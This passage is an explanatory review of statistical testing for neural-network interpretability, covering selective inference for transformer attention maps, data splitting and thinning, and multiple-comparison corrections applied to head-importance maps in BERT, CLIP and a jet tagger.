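*Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to image transformers. A region is selected if its pixels get high attention scores. Those scores depend on the whole network, so the selection rule can't be written as a simple threshold on $z$.

They treat an image of $n$ pixels as a fixed signal plus random noise:

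$$X=\mu+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,\Sigma)$$

The vector $\mu$ holds the true brightness of each pixel and can take any value. The noise is Gaussian, and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has to be known or estimated from other data.

To get a single map, they average the attention weights over the heads in each layer, add the identity matrix to represent the residual stream, and multiply the resulting matrices together. They take the row for the class token, an extra token that gathers information about the whole image, enlarge it to the size of the image, and rescale it so that its scores run from 0 to 1. The attention region $M$ is the set of pixels whose score $A_i(X)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which they set at 0.6. Because of the rescaling, some pixel always scores 1, so even an image of pure noise has an attention region.

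The null hypothesis is that the average true brightness is the same inside and outside the region:

$$H_0:\ \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\mu_i=\frac{1}{n-|M|}\sum_{i\notin M}\mu_i$$

Let $\eta$ be the vector with $1/|M|$ at each pixel inside the region and $-1/(n-|M|)$ at each pixel outside. Then $\eta^\top X$ is the observed difference in average brightness, and the test statistic is that difference divided by its standard deviation:

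$$T(X)=\frac{\eta^\top X}{\sqrt{\eta^\top\Sigma\,\eta}}$$

Suppose an image has 256 pixels with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The region covers 16 pixels and is brighter than the rest by 0.6 on average. The standard deviation of the difference is $\sqrt{1/16+1/240}\approx 0.258$, so $T=2.32$ and the naive two-sided p-value is 0.020. This p-value would be correct if someone had drawn the region before seeing the image.

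### Reducing the image to a line

A selective p-value requires the distribution of $T$ among all images that would have given the same region. With 256 pixels, these images form a complicated set in 256 dimensions. Shiraishi and colleagues make the problem manageable by also holding fixed everything about the image except $T$. The only images left to consider lie on a line:

$$X(z)=a+bz,\qquad b=\frac{\Sigma\eta}{\sqrt{\eta^\top\Sigma\,\eta}},\qquad a=X^{\text{obs}}-b\,z^{\text{obs}}$$

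Here $X^{\text{obs}}$ is the actual image and $z^{\text{obs}}$ is its value of $T$. In the example, raising $z$ by 1 makes each pixel in the region brighter by 0.242 and each pixel outside darker by 0.016. The pattern of light and dark within each part stays the same, so moving along the line changes only the contrast between the region and its surroundings.

The restriction is valid because the fixed part of the image, $X-bT$, is independent of $T$. Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference*. For a fixed region, $T$ has variance 1 and its covariance with $X$ is $b$, so its covariance with $X-bT$ is $b-b=0$. Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are independent, so fixing $X-bT$ leaves $T$ with its standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis.

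The only correction still needed is for the selection. Let $\mathcal Z$ be the set of values of $z$ at which the network, given the image $X(z)$, would select the same region as before. The selective p-value is

$$p=P\big(|Z|>|z^{\text{obs}}|\ \big|\ Z\in\mathcal Z\big)$$

where $Z$ is standard normal. This is the calculation from the threshold example, except that $\mathcal Z$ replaces "greater than 2". Suppose the region in the 256-pixel image stays the same only while $z$ is between 2.1 and 2.6. Then

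$$p=\frac{P(2.32<Z<2.6)}{P(2.1<Z<2.6)}=\frac{0.0055}{0.0132}\approx 0.42$$

If the region had stayed the same from 0.5 to 3, the p-value would have been 0.029, close to the naive 0.020. So the correction is large if the network selects the region only at contrasts near the observed one, and small if it would have selected the same region over a wide range of contrasts.

When the null hypothesis is true, the selective p-value is below 0.05 in exactly 5 percent of the images that produce a particular region. Because this holds for every possible region, it also holds across all images.

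### Searching for the truncation

Finding $\mathcal Z$ is the hard part. Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi, in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-driven Salient Region*, had already tested regions of saliency maps from convolutional networks. Most operations in these networks are piecewise linear, so each score is also piecewise linear along the line, and simple algebra gives the points where it crosses the threshold. This method doesn't work for a transformer because the softmax makes the scores curved.

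Shiraishi and colleagues instead run the network at many points along the line and check each time whether it selects the same region. A fine grid would be slow and a coarse one might miss a change, so they adapt the step to how close the scores are to the threshold. For example, if the nearest score is 0.2 away from the threshold and no score can change by more than 2 per unit of $z$, the region can't change within the next 0.1. Where the network selects a different region, the step can be longer, because the region stays different as long as one pixel is on the wrong side of the threshold. They keep the step between 0.0001 and 0.2 and locate each boundary by repeatedly halving the gap between two grid points.

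They prove that the resulting p-value approaches the exact one as the minimum step shrinks and the search covers more of the line. The proof assumes a known limit on how fast each score can change. In practice nobody knows this limit for a real network, so they use rules of thumb, such as ten times the current slope at points away from the observed value. They checked these rules against plots of the scores and found them generally reasonable, but say it is unclear whether the rules would hold for every complex transformer.

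The search has to cover the whole line because the same region may disappear and return further along. A test that uses only the interval around the observed value is still valid, but it can lose most of its power. Katsuoka and colleagues measured this loss for the lasso, a regression method that selects a few features from many. Their single-interval test required every intermediate step of the calculation to stay the same, not just the final selection. On a dataset about airfoils, the full search found 84 percent of the tested features significant, while the single-interval test found only 4 percent. On a dataset about concrete, the figures were 56 and 7 percent.

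Katsuoka and colleagues also offer software that works out $\mathcal Z$ automatically from the code of a selection method. It handles methods built from basic arithmetic and comparisons. A softmax needs exponentials, so the software would not cover the attention map of an ordinary transformer.

### False positives and power

Shiraishi and colleagues trained image transformers on 1,000 images of noise and 1,000 with a brighter region at a random position. They then generated 1,000 new noise images for each setting, ran the network on them, and tested the regions it highlighted. The settings included images of 64 to 4,096 pixels, networks of 53,000 to 12.7 million parameters, and noise that was either independent or correlated between pixels. A valid test should give a false positive in at most 5 percent of the noise images.

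| Test | How it gets a p-value | False positives at or below 5 percent in every setting? |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Treats the region as chosen in advance | No |
| Permutation | Shuffles the pixels 1,000 times and reruns the network | No |
| Bonferroni | Multiplies the naive p-value by $2^n$, the number of possible sets of pixels | Yes |
| Selective | Uses the truncated normal distribution | Yes |

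With 1,000 images, the measured rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a true rate of 6 percent could easily be mistaken for 5. Shiraishi and colleagues therefore extended the check of their own test to 10,000 noise images per setting, and the test still passed.

With correlated noise, the permutation test fails because shuffling the pixels destroys the correlation. Its failure with independent noise is harder to explain. A shuffled image then has the same distribution as the original, and rerunning the network on it repeats the selection, so in theory the test should be almost exactly valid. Shiraishi and colleagues don't discuss why it failed, so their result is a poor reason to avoid permutation tests in general.

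To compare power, they generated images with a region that was truly brighter, by 1 to 4 standard deviations of the noise. The selective test detected it much more often than the Bonferroni test in all settings. This is unsurprising, because the Bonferroni test corrects for every possible set of pixels, including many that the network could never have selected. An image of 256 pixels has $2^{256}$ such sets, or about $10^{77}$, so the difference between the region and the rest would have to be almost 19 standard deviations to be significant after the correction. Outperforming the Bonferroni test shows that the selective test is usable, but not that it has high power.

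### A brain scan without a tumour

Shiraishi and colleagues also used brain scans, 939 with a tumour and 941 without. They estimated the noise variance from 100 of the tumour-free scans, trained a network to detect tumours on 700 scans of each kind, and kept the rest for testing. For one scan with a tumour, the naive and selective p-values of the attention region were both 0.000. For one without a tumour, the naive p-value was also 0.000, but the selective p-value was 0.801. Other scans they show follow the same pattern, but they don't report an error rate across the 141 tumour-free test scans.

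They call the naive result a false positive because the scan contains no tumour, but the null hypothesis is about average brightness. Even a healthy brain has lighter and darker tissue, so an irregular region would have exactly the same true brightness as its surroundings only by coincidence. The naive test may therefore have detected a real difference of no medical interest. The 0.801 means that, under the null hypothesis, contrasts at least as large as the observed one are common among images on the line that give this region. It isn't evidence that the region and its surroundings are equally bright.

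A selective test can reveal very little when a region's score barely passed the threshold for selection. In the earlier example, where a patch scored 2.3 against a threshold of 2, an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval for the true score would run from 0.3 to 4.3. The interval that allows for selection runs from about −10 to 3.9, so it rules out very little. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that the expected width of such intervals is infinite in some problems. When the score is far above the threshold, the two kinds of interval are almost the same.

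Takeuchi's slides describe an earlier test by Miwa and colleagues that is closer to the medical question. It compares the region with the same pixels in a reference scan of a healthy brain. For a tumour-free scan, the naive p-value was again 0.00, while the selective p-value was 0.78 under the null hypothesis that every pixel in the region had the same true brightness as in the reference scan. In another comparison, based only on average brightness, the selective p-value for a tumour-free scan was 1.00. Using a reference scan prevents ordinary anatomy from being counted as a finding, provided it is in the same place in both brains. But healthy brains also differ from one another, and with enough precision the test would detect those differences.

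### From images to recordings over time

*Statistical Test for Attention in Transformers for Images and Time Series* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, extends the test to transformers that analyse measurements over time. The network highlights intervals of a recording instead of patches of an image, and the test corrects for selection on the same principle. Besides the brain scans, the 2026 version applies the test to electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. EEG suits the test because the recordings are noisy and a stretch may stand out by chance. The application shows that the method works on such data, but the test's false positive rate can only be measured where the truth is known, as in the simulations. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) takes the same approach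 to networks whose inputs are connected points, such as the electrodes of an EEG.

Pathologists' slides are so large that networks usually process them in many small pieces and give each piece an attention score. *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (2026) tests a piece that scored above a threshold. The parts of the network that produce this score are piecewise linear, so the test can find $\mathcal Z$ interval by interval instead of approximating it on a grid. The paper requires a threshold that is fixed beforehand or chosen on independent data. The same applies to the 0.6 in the image test. A researcher who tries several thresholds and keeps the one with the neatest region has made another selection that the p-value doesn't correct for.

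### What a small p-value leaves open

The selective test can show that a highlighted region differs from the rest of the input by more than noise and selection would explain, but not that the model used the region to reach its answer.

Imagine a network with random weights that happens to attend to bright patches. Given a scan with a large bright tumour, it would highlight the tumour, and the test could return a p-value near zero because the difference in brightness is real, even though the network has learned nothing about tumours. The test can also miss a good heatmap. Suppose a tumour has the same average brightness as the surrounding tissue and differs only in texture. A good network might use the texture to highlight the right place, but the null hypothesis of equal brightness would still be true. Shiraishi and colleagues point out that researchers could filter the image and compare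 another property, such as texture, instead.

The p-value calculation holds the network and the true image fixed and varies only the noise, as if a hospital scanned the same patient repeatedly under the same conditions. It doesn't cover other patients or a network retrained from a different random start.

Shiraishi and colleagues tested how far they could depart from the assumptions of the noise model. Estimating the variance from the same image caused no trouble in their experiment, but those images contained only noise. In a real scan, the estimate would count some of the anatomy as noise. They also tried five kinds of nearly Gaussian noise. One kind, flatter than the normal distribution, made the test too cautious. Three others raised the false positive rate slightly above the intended level. The test seemed to fail with the fifth, a normal distribution with an exponential tail on one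 side. Noise with a long tail of bright values is plausible, so it is worth plotting the noise before relying on the p-value.

### Choosing on one half and testing on the other

A simpler remedy is to split the data, choose the region or component on one half, and test it on the other. If the halves are independent, chance patterns in the first don't carry over to the second, so an ordinary test is valid. Neufeld and colleagues note that the researcher may explore the first half in any way, even informally and without keeping a record, whereas selective inference requires an exact selection rule.

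Data splitting works for many claims about components. A researcher could search BERT's 144 heads on 100 sentences for the one that best finds subjects, then test only that head on 100 new sentences. The p-value would need no correction for the search.

Katsuoka and colleagues describe two drawbacks of splitting the data. The selection uses only half the data, so it may pick something worse, and the test uses only the other half, so it has less power. Halving the data divides the expected $z$ by $\sqrt2$. If the expected $z$ on the full data is 3, a two-sided test at the 0.05 level would detect the effect about 85 percent of the time with the full data and about 56 percent of the time with half.

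The halves also have to be independent. Katsuoka and colleagues tested splitting on simulated data in which no feature had any effect, and put every other observation in the test half. The false positive rate was correct when the noise was independent, but too high when neighbouring observations had correlated noise, because each observation in the test half sat between two from the selection half and shared some of their noise. A researcher who split an image into alternate pixels would face the same problem, since noise in neighbouring pixels is often correlated.

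For a region in a single image, splitting the data is usually impossible. Suppose a network highlights a spot in one patient's scan, and we want to test whether anything is there. Scans of other patients can't be used, because their tumours are elsewhere or absent. Cutting the scan into left and right halves doesn't help either, because if the spot is in the left half, the right half contains no information about it. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) similarly points out that a researcher who splits the 50 US states into two groups can draw conclusions only about the states in the test group.

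Splitting becomes possible again if the hospital scans the same patient twice. The researcher can select the region on one scan and test it on the other, as long as the patient lies in the same position for both and the noise in the two scans is independent. Splitting also works when the claim is about a fixed place, such as "the network highlights this part of the brain in patients with this disease", and the scans are aligned. The researcher can then use half of the patients to choose the place and the other half to test it.

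### Making two images out of one

Data thinning imitates a second scan by adding noise. For a pixel $Y$ with Gaussian noise of known variance $\sigma^2$, the researcher draws a random number $\zeta$ with mean 0 and variance $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\sigma^2$, and sets

$$Y^{\text{sel}}=\epsilon Y+\zeta,\qquad Y^{\text{test}}=(1-\epsilon)Y-\zeta$$

The fraction $\epsilon$ determines how much of the information goes to selection. The two parts add up to $Y$, and their covariance is $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\sigma^2-\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\sigma^2=0$, so they are independent. Take a pixel with value 10, $\sigma=2$ and $\epsilon=0.5$. The added number has standard deviation 1. If it is 0.6, the parts are 5.6 and 4.4. Doubling them returns them to the original scale, as 11.2 and 8.8. Repeating this for every pixel gives two complete images of the same brain, and the researcher can run the network on one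 and test the region on the other.

The noise in each of these images has a standard deviation 1.41 times as large as in the original. The network may highlight a different region in the noisier image, and the researcher tests that region rather than the one in the original map. The result may therefore not answer a doctor's question about the original region.

Thinning also fails if the assumed variance is wrong. If the researcher assumes $s^2$ when the true variance is $\sigma^2$, the covariance between the parts is $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)(\sigma^2-s^2)$. Underestimating the variance makes this covariance positive, so some of the noise that helped select the region is also present in the test data. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) describes this problem for researchers who sort cells into clusters and then test for differences between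 them. They need the variance within each cluster to thin the data, but until they know the clusters, they can only justify using the variance of the whole sample, which includes the differences they are looking for. The same problem arises when an image contains an unknown tumour.

Neufeld and colleagues also review methods that select on noisier data and then run a selective test on the complete data. In their simulation of testing groups found by a decision tree, these methods gave narrower intervals than splitting or thinning for selections of the same quality. Adding even a little noise can greatly narrow the very wide intervals of the ordinary selective test. However, researchers again have to work out the truncation for each selection method, and in that simulation the noise variance also had to be known.

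## Testing a whole grid of heads, neurons or layers

A selective p-value corrects for the choice of one region. In a map of heads, neurons or layers, researchers usually test every cell and mark the ones that pass, so they have to correct for the number of tests.

### The salmon and the random BERT

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, scanned one dead fish for five and a half minutes while showing it 15 photographs of people. They divided the scan into voxels (small cubes of tissue) and tested whether the signal in each voxel was stronger during the photographs than during rest. Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels passed at p < 0.001, including a cluster inside the brain cavity.

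At a threshold of 0.001, 8,064 tests produce about eight false positives on average. The researchers found 16, which is not so surprising because they had smoothed the scan, as is usual, so neighbouring voxels shared noise and false positives came in clumps. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of voxels, no active voxels remained, even at a threshold of 0.25. Bennett said in Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People* that the aim was to encourage the minority of researchers who still reported uncorrected results to start correcting them.

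The random-BERT map in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* plots layers against principal components, the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. With 300 film-review sentences, any correlation with sentiment beyond about ±0.113 has p < 0.05 and is coloured, although a correlation just past that threshold accounts for little more than 1 percent of the variation. The paper deliberately omits a correction for multiple comparisons and states that the coloured cells are not expected to survive one.

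However, a correction only guards against chance correlations. The probing experiments showed that even a random network's activations carry some information about sentiment, so a few of these weak correlations may be real and would remain significant after any correction in a large enough sample.

### How many false positives to expect

Suppose a researcher tests all 144 heads of BERT for a role that none of them has, and marks every head with p < 0.05. The expected number of false positives is 144 × 0.05 = 7.2. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one is

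$$1-0.95^{144}\approx 0.9994$$

The number of marked heads varies between maps with a standard deviation of 2.6, so neither three nor eleven would be unusual. Hartman's *Dead Salmons of Interpretability* has an interactive version with thousands of voxels of pure noise, where readers can drag the threshold and watch the significant cells change.

The expected number of false positives is still 7.2 if the heads are correlated, but the probability of at least one is no longer 0.9994. In the extreme case of 144 identical heads, 95 percent of maps would have no false positives and 5 percent would have 144. A large block of marked heads may therefore be much weaker evidence than the same number of marks on independent heads.

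The relevant number of tests is the number the researcher ran, so it is still 144 if someone tests all 144 heads but prints only the layer with the most marks.

### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests $m$. With 144 heads and a threshold of 0.05, a head counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. The probability of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, cannot exceed the sum of the false-positive probabilities of the separate tests, which is at most 144 × 0.05/144 = 0.05. This bound holds even if the tests are not independent, for example because some heads resemble one another.

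The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and declares the first $k$ results significant. Here $q$ is the false discovery rate the researcher will accept. With ten heads and $q=0.05$, the calculation might go like this:

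| Rank | p-value | Below 0.05? | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Within the limit? | Below the Bonferroni limit of 0.005? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | Yes | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | Yes | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.009 | Yes | 0.015 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.012 | Yes | 0.020 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.021 | Yes | 0.025 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 0.034 | Yes | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.041 | Yes | 0.035 | No | No |
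| 8 | 0.048 | Yes | 0.040 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.20 | No | 0.045 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.60 | No | 0.050 | No | No |

Eight heads pass without a correction, five under Benjamini–Hochberg and two under Bonferroni.

Every head up to the last one whose p-value is within its limit counts as a finding, so a head can pass even if its own p-value is above its limit. If the p-values at ranks 6 to 8 had been 0.034, 0.036 and 0.039, the eighth would have been within its limit of 0.040, and all eight heads would have counted as findings even though the sixth and seventh were above their limits.

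A false discovery rate of 0.05 is an average over many studies, so the false share in any one study can be higher. If one of these five heads is false, the share is 20 percent. When no cell has a real effect, any finding makes the false share 100 percent, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. This is why Benjamini–Hochberg limits false positives on a dead salmon, even though it is more lenient than family-wise methods when some effects are real.

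The usual proof covers independent tests and some kinds of positive correlation. Heads in one network might not meet either condition. A version that is valid under any dependence divides every limit by $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m$, which is 2.93 for ten tests. Only one of the ten heads in the table would pass this version, fewer than pass Bonferroni.

Bonferroni is the safer option if a paper will make a claim about each marked head, because even one false positive would become a false claim. If the map is only used to pick candidates for ablation experiments, a few false positives just waste some computing time, and Benjamini–Hochberg will miss fewer of the heads that have a real effect.

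### Comparing every cell with the largest cell

A permutation test can account for the correlation between heads. Suppose the map shows how strongly each head's activity correlates with sentiment. The researcher shuffles the sentiment labels among the sentences, recalculates the whole map, and records only its largest absolute value. Repeating this 999 times gives the distribution of the largest absolute value in a map with no real effects. The researcher then compares the absolute value of every cell in the real map with that distribution.

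Suppose the brightest cell in the real map is 0.24, and 19 of the 999 shuffled maps have a largest cell of at least 0.24. The brightest cell's corrected p-value is then (1 + 19)/1,000 = 0.020. If 140 shuffled maps have a largest cell of at least 0.19, a second cell at 0.19 has a corrected p-value of 0.141. These p-values already account for testing 144 heads, because the largest cell in each shuffled map is taken over all 144.

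If the heads are independent, the largest-cell test has almost no advantage over Bonferroni. Over 144 heads, Bonferroni requires a two-sided $z$ of 3.58, and the largest-cell test would require about 3.57. But if the 12 heads in each layer were exact copies of one another, only 12 different tests would remain, and the largest-cell threshold would fall to 2.86. The permutation test would give this lower threshold without anyone having to measure how similar the heads are.

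The cells have to be on a common scale. If one head's scores are ten times as noisy as the others', that head will supply most of the largest values and hide real effects elsewhere. Dividing each cell by its standard error usually solves this.

The largest-cell test also needs fewer null draws. The smallest p-value that $B$ draws can give is $1/(B+1)$, so a separate Monte Carlo test for each head with a Bonferroni correction requires

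$$\frac{1}{B+1}\le\frac{0.05}{144}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad B\ge 2{,}879$$

With 2,878 draws, no head could pass, however strong its effect. Running 2,879 draws takes little compute if each one shuffles the labels, but it may take a lot if each one is a newly randomised network.

This limit applies to the experiments in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which compare each layer of BERT with 100 random networks. The smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, but a Bonferroni correction over 12 layers would require 0.0042. The paper doesn't mention a correction across layers. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, 0.0099 would be enough if at least three layers reached it. The finding that BERT's middle layers beat random networks on parts of speech could therefore survive Benjamini–Hochberg but not Bonferroni.

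### How many independent observations there are

Correcting for the number of cells doesn't help if the p-value in each cell is wrong, and a common reason is that the researcher has counted the wrong thing. Suppose a test uses 200 tokens, 20 from each of ten prompts. Tokens from one prompt share a topic, a style and often a template, so a head tends to treat them alike. If the correlation between tokens from the same prompt is $\rho$ and each prompt supplies $m$ tokens, then $n$ tokens are worth

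$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho=0.3$ this is 200/6.7, or about 30. A test that assumes 200 independent tokens and reports $z=3$, with a p-value of 0.003, should have reported $z=1.16$ and a p-value of 0.25.

More tokens from the same prompts hardly help. At this correlation, ten prompts are equivalent to at most 10/0.3, or about 33, independent tokens, no matter how many tokens each prompt supplies. Two tokens from each of 100 prompts are equivalent to about 154. The correlation makes averages over prompts less precise, but it can make a comparison between two tokens of the same prompt more precise, because whatever the tokens share cancels out.

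The simplest remedy is to average the scores within each prompt and test the ten averages. A permutation test must also shuffle whole prompts. If five prompts are positive and five negative, there are only 252 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004, and no head can pass with a Bonferroni correction over 144 heads. A t-test on the ten averages can give a smaller p-value, but it assumes they are roughly normally distributed, which is hard to check with only ten.

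The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. If a researcher fills one template with 200 different names, the 200 prompts can support a claim about that template. For a claim about English sentences, the unit is closer to the template, so the researcher has a sample of only one. For a claim about what this kind of network learns, the unit is a training run.

### What an average hides

Each cell of a component map usually shows an average over prompts, and very different heads can have the same average. Suppose removing a head lowers the model's score by these amounts:

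| Head | Drop in score | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 on every prompt | 0.5 |
| B | 1.0 on half of the prompts, 0 on the rest | 0.5 |
| C | 1.5 on 60 percent of the prompts, −1.0 on the rest | 0.5 |

The map shows all three heads in the same colour, although removing head C *helps* the model on four prompts out of ten. A significance test doesn't separate them either. With 200 independent prompts, $z$ would be about 14 for head B and about 5.8 for head C, so both would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 144 heads.

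The blog post *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes two real cases. In the first, a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A learned feature seemed important across the whole dataset, but its activations showed that it was involved only when the names came in one of the two possible orders. The second case involves steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its answers in a chosen direction. On a set of questions about gun rights, the average effect rose smoothly as expected, but a sizeable fraction of individual examples moved the opposite way.

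The post recommends reporting the variance next to the mean. This would distinguish the three heads in the table, whose standard deviations are 0, 0.5 and 1.2, but it wouldn't show why a head varies. A researcher who already suspects a cause, such as the order of the names, can check how much of the variance it explains. Trying one explanation after another until one fits would bring back the problem of running many tests, as the post acknowledges.

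### Tests for head roles in BERT

In 2021, attention studies mostly labelled heads by comparing their average scores with a threshold, which differed from paper to paper. In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) wrote that they knew of no earlier work that tested such labels statistically, and proposed a single test for all the labels.

For each role, they defined a "sieve", the set of tokens that a head with that role should attend to. The sieve for a local head is the tokens within about two positions, for a syntactic head the grammatically related words, for a block head the tokens of the same sentence, and for a delimiter head the special tokens that mark the start of the input and the end of each sentence. The score is the average attention weight inside the sieve divided by the average over the whole input. If the sieve contains two tokens of a 20-token input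 and they receive half of the attention between them, the score is 0.25/0.05 = 5. A head that spread its attention evenly would score 1.

Pande and colleagues fine-tuned BERT separately for four language tasks and calculated one score per input for 1,000 inputs from each. They assigned a head a role if a one-sided test rejected the null hypothesis that its mean score was at most 3 (p < 0.05). On average, 73 percent of heads counted as delimiter heads and 9 percent had no role. About 71 percent of the syntactic heads were also local heads, which they attribute to grammatically related words tending to be close together. Because the test includes no comparison with a position rule, it cannot distinguish heads that follow syntax from heads that follow position.

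Using one score per input avoids treating tokens as independent. But the paper mentions no multiple-testing correction for its more than 2,000 tests across heads, roles and tasks. If every true mean had been exactly 3, about 5 percent of the tests, or more than 100, would have produced a false label. Only 1.8 percent of the p-values fell between 0.05 and 0.95, so most heads were well above or below the threshold, and the real number of false labels is probably much lower.

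The threshold is harder to defend because it was derived from the same scores it was used to test. Pande and colleagues calculated that the mean score over all heads, roles and inputs was about 2.8, then rounded up to 3. A head therefore counts as having a role, roughly, if it scores above the average for this particular collection of heads and roles.

They introduced the test partly because a few extreme inputs can inflate an average, and they show a head that would get a label based on its sample average but fails the test. However, the test still only evaluates the mean. Suppose a head scores 30 on a tenth of the inputs and 1 on the rest. Its mean is 3.9 and its standard deviation is 8.7, so with 1,000 inputs $z$ is about 3.3 and the p-value is about 0.0005. The head would get the label despite showing no sign of the role on 90% of inputs. Testing the share of inputs that score above 3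 would have revealed this.

### A vision-transformer head that responds to animals

In *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested one head in layer 22 of CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Earlier work had reported that this head responds strongly to animals. For each image patch, they measured how far the head's output pointed in the direction of the phrase "a photo of an animal", which gave a heatmap over the image. They then averaged the heatmap's absolute values to get one score per image.

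The null hypothesis was that images with and without animals have the same distribution of scores. The test statistic was the difference in mean score divided by its standard error. The researchers shuffled the image labels 10,000 times to get a p-value. With at least 45 real images and a 10 percent significance level, the test detected a difference almost every time.

The paper's main purpose is to supplement small samples with AI-generated images. Its method rejects the null hypothesis if the real images alone are significant at 10 percent, or if they are significant at 15 percent and the real and generated images together are significant at 10 percent. The false positive rate therefore cannot exceed 15 percent, however unrealistic the generated images are.

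Bashari and colleagues make no correction across heads and don't need one, because they tested a single head that other researchers had already singled out. CLIP's image network has 24 layers of 16 heads. If they had searched all 384 at the 10 percent level, they could have expected about 38 false positives. But testing one head doesn't show whether it is special, since many of the other 383 might respond to the same difference.

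That difference is also narrower than one between animals and everything else, because the animal images showed three breeds of dog and the others showed lighters, tennis balls and stinkhorns, a kind of mushroom. The image is the right unit for a claim about these six categories, but for a claim about animals in general, the unit is closer to the category. A permutation test that shuffled whole categories could not give a p-value below 0.05, because there are only 20 ways to divide six categories into two groups of three.

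In the paper's control experiment, Bashari and colleagues compared two groups of categories that contained no animals. The groups had similar scores in the real photographs, as the researchers had hoped, but clearly different scores in the generated images. So this head's score can separate two groups of images for reasons that have nothing to do with animals. The score is also ambiguous because it uses absolute values, so a patch that points strongly away from "animal" raises it as much as one that points towards it.

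### Head importance across five training runs

Each cell in the jet-tagger map is an average over five trained networks, so the unit of analysis is the training run. Rai and Ganguly put an asterisk on the 12 of 16 heads whose mean drop was more than two standard deviations. They don't mention a correction for testing 16 heads.

The rule is stricter than it sounds because the standard error of a mean over five runs is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt5$. A mean of exactly two standard deviations therefore gives a $t$ of 4.47 and a two-sided p-value of 0.011. Bonferroni correction over 16 heads requires a p-value of 0.0031, or a mean of about 2.8 standard deviations. The standard deviations ranged from 0.050 to 0.056, so the correction would raise the required drop in score from about 0.11 to about 0.16. This wouldn't affect the six heads in the candidate circuit. The weakest of them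 lowered the score by about 0.54 in the one network for which the paper gives enough detail to calculate this.

A more serious problem is that the same cell may not mean the same thing in all five networks. Nothing distinguishes a layer's heads by position at initialisation, so separate runs should put the same role in different positions. Yet the strongest head in the first layer was the second one in every run. If the position were random, all five runs would agree about once in 256 attempts.

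Rai and Ganguly take the stability as evidence that the circuit reflects the task and the data rather than the random start. It is more likely that the runs were not independent, perhaps because they shared starting weights. In that case, the five runs would provide less evidence than five independent ones, and the standard deviations would be too small. If the runs were independent, a researcher would have to match heads by what they do before averaging them. Averaging by position would combine the high score of a strong head in one run with the lower scores of different heads in the others, making the strong heads look middling.

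The paper also tests the six heads as a group. It measures accuracy by the probability that the network scores a random top-quark jet above a random jet of the other kind, where guessing gives 0.5. The network reached 0.953 with only the six heads active, compared with 0.979 for the full network. Of 200 random sets of six heads, eight did at least as well, which gives a p-value of 9/201, or 0.045. The set is therefore only just significantly better than random sets at the usual 0.05 threshold, even though the individual cells show very large effects. Rai and Ganguly attribute this to redundancy, since many different sets of six heads retain much of the information.

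### When every cell is significant

Correcting for multiple tests doesn't filter out tiny effects, because they pass even the stricter threshold when the sample is large enough. With 32,000 independent sentences, a head whose activity correlates with sentiment at only 0.02 reaches a $z$ of 3.58 and passes the Bonferroni threshold for 144 heads. Few heads in a trained network have exactly zero correlation with anything, so as the sample grows, nearly every head in the heatmap eventually becomes significant.

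The clear-cut p-values in *The heads hypothesis* partly reflect its large sample. Pande and colleagues took the shortage of p-values between 0.05 and 0.95 as a sign that their threshold of 3 separates the heads well. But if a head's scores have a standard deviation of 2, then with 1,000 inputs its p-value is likely to fall in that range only if its mean score is within about 0.1 of the threshold. With ten inputs, that margin would be about 1. A large sample therefore produces decisive p-values at almost any threshold, even if the heads' mean scores vary continuously, with no gap at 3.

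Their null hypothesis still has an advantage over the usual one. They test whether the mean exceeds 3, rather than whether it differs from 1, the value for an indifferent head, so tiny preferences don't count as roles. The same approach works for correlations. If a researcher decides in advance that anything below 0.1 is too weak to matter and tests against 0.1, a head with a correlation of 0.02 will stay unmarked however many sentences the test includes. In the heatmap, colour can show the effect size, and an outline can mark the cells whose corrected confidence interval lies entirely above 0.1.

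## Testing whether the highlighted components do the work

A head can pass all the tests described so far and still have no effect on the model's answers. To find out whether it has an effect, researchers have to switch off the highlighted component, or replace its output with another, and see how the model's behaviour changes.

### Ablation and patching

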